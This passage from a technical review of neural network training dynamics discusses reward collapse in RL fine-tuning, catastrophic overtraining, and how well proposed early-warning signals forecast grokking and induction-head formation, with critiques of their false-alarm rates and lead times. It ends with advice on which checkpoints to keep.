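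Reward can also collapse along with performance. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a coding agent whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps, while its held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. The model began to write commands out as text instead of running them, and its average number of turns per task dropped from nine to one. Once nearly every response in a group fails, GRPO has no better responses to reinforce. A penalty for moving away from the original model then dominated the updates, at 150 times its initial size, but did not restore the lost behaviour.

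*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested whether penalising long wrong answers causes collapse. All runs rewarded short correct answers, and some also included the penalty. Every run with the penalty eventually collapsed, even at the weakest setting. A run counted as collapsed if responses became very short and accuracy stayed at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps or more. Collapse tended to come earlier with stronger penalties, but the timing was irregular.

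A single training collapse is weak evidence about its cause. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), accuracy in one run of a small Gemma 4 model fell to zero during a spike in the loss. The collapse did not recur when the researchers repeated the run with the same random seeds. If they had changed the reward before repeating the run, they might have credited the change with preventing the collapse.

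### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

A reversal can also appear only after the next stage of training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on the ARC science questions. Its overall performance dropped to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

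The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. The effect began in the smaller model at about 2.5 trillion tokens, so if it depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In a linear network with two layers of size d, pretraining learns features one by one, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s², but it also enlarges the weights that amplify noise. Random noise with standard deviation γ in the weights then adds an error of about 2dγ²s. Learning the feature therefore increases the noisy network's error if s is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.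 Learning a feature of strength 3 then removes an error of 9 but adds 6, while learning one of strength 1 removes 1 but adds 2.

The OLMo checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more training tokens. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. On several tasks, longer pretraining eventually made results worse, even with the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Smaller updates reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

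Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate matters more than the number of tokens alone. Under plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, cutting the learning rate lets sharpness rise. Language models use other training methods, but the researchers found a similar pattern in their estimated sharpness. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. At the same point, the model began to lose more of its general skills when fine-tuned.

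Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but an experiment by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) makes a causal role more likely. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. These models could be worse than conventional ones at the end of pretraining, but were consistently better after fine-tuning, including in runs with very long pretraining.

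The two explanations are compatible. The small models of Springer and colleagues all ended training with a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain why longer runs were more sensitive. But a longer run with the same schedule shape also takes more steps at a low rate, so the experiment does not fully separate the two causes. Under either explanation, the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best one to fine-tune.

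## Predicting late training from early measurements

When a held-out curve is flat, an early measurement could help researchers decide whether to continue training. It might predict whether the network will generalise at all, when it will do so, or how well it will perform afterwards, but a measurement that predicts one of these may not predict the others. Suppose a signal appears at step 1,000 in every network that later generalises, and those networks generalise anywhere between steps 3,000 and 40,000. The signal helps to predict whether a network will generalise but barely helps to predict when. It also doesn't predict final accuracy, since a network can leave its plateau and settle at a middling level, as in the semi-grokking runs of Varma and colleagues.

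### What a fair test requires

Many quantities change during training, so it is easy to find one that changes before test accuracy does, but much harder to show that it can forecast anything. In the unreviewed preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) argues that most proposed warning signals have never been properly tested as forecasts.

In a fair test, the researcher fixes the signal, the alarm threshold and the definition of generalisation before seeing the results. The test includes runs that never generalise, since otherwise an alarm that always goes off would get a perfect score. It also uses random seeds, and preferably tasks, that played no part in choosing the threshold. The signal should do better than a simple baseline, such as the average time that earlier runs took to generalise. The researcher should also report how far ahead of the jump the alarm went off,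 because a rule that only detects the jump as it happens can look as accurate as one that gives useful warning.

Suppose 20 of 100 runs generalise late, and a signal fires in 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest.

| | Generalises late | Does not generalise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Signal does not fire | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The signal catches nearly all the late generalisers, but only 18 of its 34 alarms, or 53 per cent, are correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, because only 2 of the 66 runs without one, or 3 per cent, go on to generalise. If the signal fired in 5 per cent instead of 20 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, 82 per cent of its alarms would be correct. This share also depends on how common late generalisation is. If only 5 runs in 100 generalised late, about 19 per cent of the original signal's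 alarms would be correct.

Researchers can seldom be sure that a run would never have generalised, because they may have stopped it too soon. Howe therefore separates runs that ended too early from runs in which the network could not have learned the skill.

### Oscillations in the first epochs

One of the first proposed signals comes from the training curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported that certain oscillations in the first few epochs predict grokking that occurs much later. They detected these oscillations with a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve down into waves of different frequencies. An oscillating curve has stronger high-frequency waves than a smoothly falling one. The method takes little extra work because it needs only a short stretch of a curve that most researchers already record.

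The researchers attribute the oscillations to the network's escape from steep regions of the loss around local minima. They also connect the oscillations to slingshots, although networks can grok without slingshots. In a blog post about the work, they caution that a high learning rate can strengthen oscillations without directly leading to grokking. A predictor based on oscillation strength could therefore forecast grokking merely because the learning rate is high. To rule this out, a test would have to compare runs with the same settings, or show that oscillation strength improves on predictions made from the settings alone.

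The signal is meant to predict whether a network will grok, but not when. Howe uses it as one of several baselines and criticises earlier work for not reporting lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate.

### Dropout and the encoding of numbers

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, looked for early signs of grokking in a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on half of the addition table modulo 53. At several points in training, they froze the weights and tested the network 100 times on the same held-out sums, each time switching off a random 30 per cent of its units. The variance in accuracy across the 100 tests was close to zero during memorisation, rose sharply as the network began to generalise, and fell back to near zero afterwards.

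This peak is partly expected, because accuracy has little room to vary when a network gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right. For a prediction that is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at 1 per cent accuracy and 0.25 at 50 per cent. The measure also requires labelled test data, and anyone who has those can observe the rise in test accuracy directly.

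They then varied the share of units switched off. After 1,000 epochs, test accuracy had begun to rise but dropped when they switched off even a few units. After 1,500 epochs, switching off up to 20 per cent hardly affected it. These measurements show how robust the general solution becomes, but they were taken when generalisation was already under way.

Grokking can be predicted somewhat earlier from the network's encoding of the numbers. Salah and Yevick measured the cosine similarity between the encodings of every pair of numbers. Faint diagonal bands appeared in the resulting grid around epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum. The bands were clearer by epoch 450, when test accuracy started to rise, so they preceded the rise by about 150 epochs at most. When the researchers froze the encoding at its random initial values, the bands never formed and the network did not grok.

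They also propose the share of inactive hidden units as a predictor, but their descriptions of how it changes conflict. In their summary, the share falls as the network generalises, but in their account of the experiment, it falls during memorisation and rises later. They did not set an alarm threshold for any of these measures or report false-alarm rates.

### Curvature and the order of training steps

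Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, an unreviewed preprint, tracks a quantity called the commutator defect. It measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network trains on batch A and then batch B, and another copy on B and then A:

defect = ‖weights after A, B − weights after B, A‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

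where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights. If the loss were a straight slope for both batches, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. Suppose instead that a network has one weight, and both batches have a slope of 1 but curvatures of 1 and 10. With η = 0.1, training on A first lowers the weight by 0.10 in total, and training on B first lowers it by 0.19. The defect is 0.09/0.01 = 9.

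The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. If both slopes in this example were 0.1 instead of 1, the defect would be 90 with the same curvatures. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data, so some of the defect's growth after memorisation may come from dividing by small gradients.

Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. With weight decay, the models grokked four of the operations but not the other two. Xu counted a warning when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. Reaching that accuracy took roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, depending on the operation.

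The defect also grew in networks that did not generalise. For the two operations that never grokked, it reached 30 to 50 times its early value, well above the tenfold threshold. It eventually grew at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early in training, so an observer could tell them apart only in hindsight. When Xu trained networks on the four successful operations without weight decay, the defect accelerated similarly, but only one of the 12 runs grokked, at step 41,700. That run would have counted as a failure if Xu had stopped it at step 40,000. Xu concludes that growth in the defect indicates that the loss landscape is changing, but not whether the network will generalise.

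In a second preprint, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu applied the same alarm to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 sequences tracks how deeply brackets are nested. In nearly all the successful runs, the alarm went off before the network generalised, but one SCAN network generalised without triggering it.

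Xu emphasises that the warning can cover more than 95 per cent of a slow run. However, six of the Dyck runs show that a long warning does not make the forecast precise.

| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Generalisation at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |

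At the higher learning rate, the alarm came at the same measurement in all three runs, but one network took more than twice as long as another to generalise. At the lower rate, the network with the earliest alarm generalised last.

The formula that Xu fitted to the SCAN runs does not solve this problem:

lead time = 0.149 × (step of generalisation)^1.18

Calculating the lead time requires already knowing when the network will generalise. The formula also fails for slow runs. The slowest SCAN run generalised at step 115,000 and had an actual lead of 112,000 steps, but the formula gives about 140,000, which is longer than the run took to generalise.

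The definition of generalisation can change the lead time just as much. In one Dyck run with a learning rate of 0.01, the alarm went off at step 900, when test accuracy first reached 98 per cent. Accuracy then fluctuated and did not stay at that level for three measurements in a row until step 11,900. The lead time was therefore zero if generalisation means first reaching 98 per cent, or 11,000 steps if it means staying there for three measurements.

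The preprint also reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of these networks generalised. But a false positive is an alarm in a run that fails to generalise, so the claim depends on how many of the six runs set off the alarm.

### Spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* attempts to forecast the time of generalisation. If p_k is the share of the internal signals' total variance along direction k, and there are d directions, then spectral entropy is

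H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

With four directions, equal shares give H = 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give H = 0.12. Falling entropy means the signals are concentrating in fewer directions.

In the main experiment, ten small transformers trained on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. Their entropy started at about 0.78 and fell steadily. The average value at the moment of generalisation was 0.609, which the preprint treats as a critical threshold. The fitted formula for the remaining time is

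remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

Halving the gap to the threshold multiplies the remaining time by 0.5^1.65, or about 0.32. The predicted remaining time is about 11,900 steps at a gap of 0.16, 3,800 at 0.08, and 1,200 at 0.04.

The formula has an R² of 0.543, so it accounts for about 54 per cent of the variation in remaining time. The 95 per cent prediction interval extends about 6,000 steps either side of the forecast. A forecast of 3,800 steps therefore means that generalisation could be imminent or almost 10,000 steps away.

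The preprint reports an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, measured from the first forecast with an error below 20 per cent to the point where the network generalises. Nobody can identify that forecast during the run, because its error becomes known only after the network has generalised. The preprint's headline error of 4.1 per cent comes from the last step before generalisation, when predicting immediate generalisation would have been almost exactly right.

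A simple baseline could also predict fairly well early in training. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula predicts about 13,300 steps, close to the average of 14,360 that the ten networks took to generalise. A constant guess of 14,360 would have an error below 20 per cent from the first step for every network that generalised between about steps 12,000 and 17,900. In another experiment with five seeds, it would have worked for two networks but been far too low for one that took 26,500 steps. The preprint compares the entropy gap with six other predictors, including the weight norm, but not with a forecast based on the average duration and the steps already completed.

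The threshold is also less sharp than the preprint claims. The preprint states that entropy fell below 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs, but it also reports that entropy at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy fell steadily, a run that generalised at 0.654 could not already have crossed the threshold. The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within five measurements. When the networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, that rule gave warning in only five of ten runs.

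All ten runs in the main experiment generalised, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A false alarm did occur in a separate comparison, which included a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network's internal signals had become concentrated in directions that did not help with addition, which shows that entropy can fall without the network finding a useful structure.

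### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Howe comes closest to a fair test, though for induction, a skill that researchers already understand well. Induction lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, the model predicts "B". This relies on two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. One head looks up the previous token, and the other uses this information to find what followed the earlier "A". Olsson and colleagues had already described this mechanism in 2022, including that the previous-token head forms first.

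Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Another 15 runs could not develop induction because either their data contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. The alarm went off when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Induction counted as learned when the model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats of loss (making the correct token about 7.4 times as probable) at two consecutive measurements.

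The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models learned it (rank correlation 0.977). In the median run, the alarm came 975 steps before the model learned induction. A threshold on the training loss, chosen to work as well as possible, had the same rank correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe used half the seeds to set a prediction interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and checked it on the other half. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new configurations. In the last of these tests, the interval was proportional to the time of the alarm.

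| Test | What was new | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Random seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

These are good results, but the task was easier than the correlation suggests. Under the first configuration, a constant guess of 6,525 steps would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm improved on this by narrowing the uncertainty to 150 steps either way.

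Howe also tried to make the rule fail, using a second kind of artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without repetition. The previous-token head formed in all ten models that could not develop induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each of them. Howe had predicted this failure and prepared a stricter rule, which also required some early copying behaviour at the same measurement. The stricter rule gave no false alarms in those ten runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did develop induction.

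The fixed interval failed when training slowed down. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came after roughly the same fraction of the total time, with a median of 84 per cent. This led to the proportional rule used in the third blind test:

1.11 × alarm step ≤ step of induction ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

After an alarm at step 5,000, induction should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This interval is more than four times as wide as the fixed one, but the rule behind it also works at other training speeds. Howe has no explanation for the 84 per cent.

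The stricter rule had no false alarms in 33 runs in which induction could not develop, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. Howe designed, ran and scored all the tests, and recorded the predictions in Howe's own public repository rather than with an independent registry. In public Pythia and OLMo models, which other groups trained, the previous-token head also forms before induction. These models cannot be used to check the forecasts for individual seeds, because each public configuration comes from a single training run.

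### Signals that fail when the training method changes

Howe's tests on grokking had more mixed results. They used 466 existing runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST, including some in which the experimenter had deliberately changed when the network generalised. On new seeds from familiar settings, a forecaster that combined several measurements predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60 per cent of the delay. In these tests, it gave no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure.

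This forecaster failed when Howe applied it to runs with a fixed weight norm. It had learned to use the norm to avoid false alarms, but in these runs the norm no longer had its usual relation to generalisation. A simpler measure of the content of the network's internal signals still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. In arithmetic runs where networks had built the right structure but could not generalise, no forecaster kept false alarms at or below 5 per cent. These networks showed more apparent progress than many successful ones did before they generalised.

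A spectral signal that required no labels at first looked better than any of these. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in an initial validation but failed the confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance. It gave false alarms on new runs, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the deliberate changes to the training method. This signal differs from the spectral entropy described above, so its failure does not refute the entropy results, but those results have not passed such a test in their preprint either.

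### Why known solutions make poor general forecasts

The more a measure depends on the details of a solution, the fewer tasks it can forecast. Restricted and excluded loss both require knowing the algorithm for modular addition and the key frequencies of the finished network. Howe's alarm requires knowing that induction depends on a previous-token head. After analysing one network, researchers can use such measures to monitor new networks that learn the same task in the same way. They cannot use them for a skill whose mechanism nobody has identified, or for a network that finds a different solution, such as the pizza algorithm instead of the clock.

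General measures such as curvature and entropy avoid this problem, but they also pick up many changes that do not lead to generalisation. Both kinds of measure are harder to test on large models. Howe notes that a company usually trains a frontier model only once and has no matching runs in which the skill could not develop. Small models can provide such runs, but a false-alarm rate measured on small models may not apply to a large one.

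### When a flat curve justifies more training

The best reason to continue a run with flat accuracy is that networks with similar data, design and training settings have generalised late on the same task. The flat curve itself is not evidence that a jump is coming. A falling held-out loss is another reason to continue, even if accuracy has not moved. If the run relies on weight decay and has lasted only a small fraction of the decay's half-life, its slow phase has hardly begun. There is little point in continuing if rounding now prevents most training examples from producing a useful gradient.

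Whether to continue a run depends on the compute it needs as well as the probability that the network will generalise. In the false-alarm example, suppose that continuing a run takes one unit of compute and that a network that generalises is worth three units. Continuing all 100 runs takes 100 units and produces networks worth 60. Continuing only the 34 runs with an alarm takes 34 units and produces networks worth 54, although almost half of the alarms are false. An imperfect signal can therefore be useful, provided that its error rates were measured on runs similar to the one in question.

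An extension also needs a limit, because without one no result could count against the alarm. With Howe's proportional rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would justify training until step 6,800. If the skill has not appeared by then, the forecast has failed, and continuing requires a new reason. The rule needs retesting after a change to the learning rate, batch size or weight decay, because the timing may also have changed.

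### Which checkpoints to keep

Training runs would still need checkpoints even with better forecasts, because networks can lose what they have learned. According to the spectral-entropy preprint, Prakash and Martin trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images for about 10 million steps. It generalised late, but its test accuracy later collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

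Prakash and Martin, in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, propose a way to detect such a decline without any training or test data. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys the learned pattern but keeps the same numbers, and compare the shuffled matrix's spectrum with what theory predicts for a random matrix. Large outliers, which they call correlation traps, indicate overfitting. The method detects a decline as it begins but doesn't forecast it far ahead, so undoing the damage still requires an earlier checkpoint.

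Saving checkpoints at growing intervals covers a long run with fewer checkpoints. If each checkpoint comes at a step number 25 per cent higher than the last, 32 checkpoints cover the period from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000, while saving every 1,000 steps would take 1,000 checkpoints. An alarm or a sudden change in held-out performance is a good reason to save more often for a while.

Some checkpoints are worth keeping regardless of this schedule. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and the one with the highest held-out accuracy may come from different steps, and it may not be clear until later which is more useful. If the training labels contain errors, the checkpoint from the first minimum in held-out error may preserve corrections that later training destroys. For a language model that will be fine-tuned, it is better to fine-tune several pretraining checkpoints briefly and compare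 the results. The chosen checkpoint should then be scored on test data that wasn't used in the selection, because the best of 32 checkpoints on a small validation set may rank first partly by chance.
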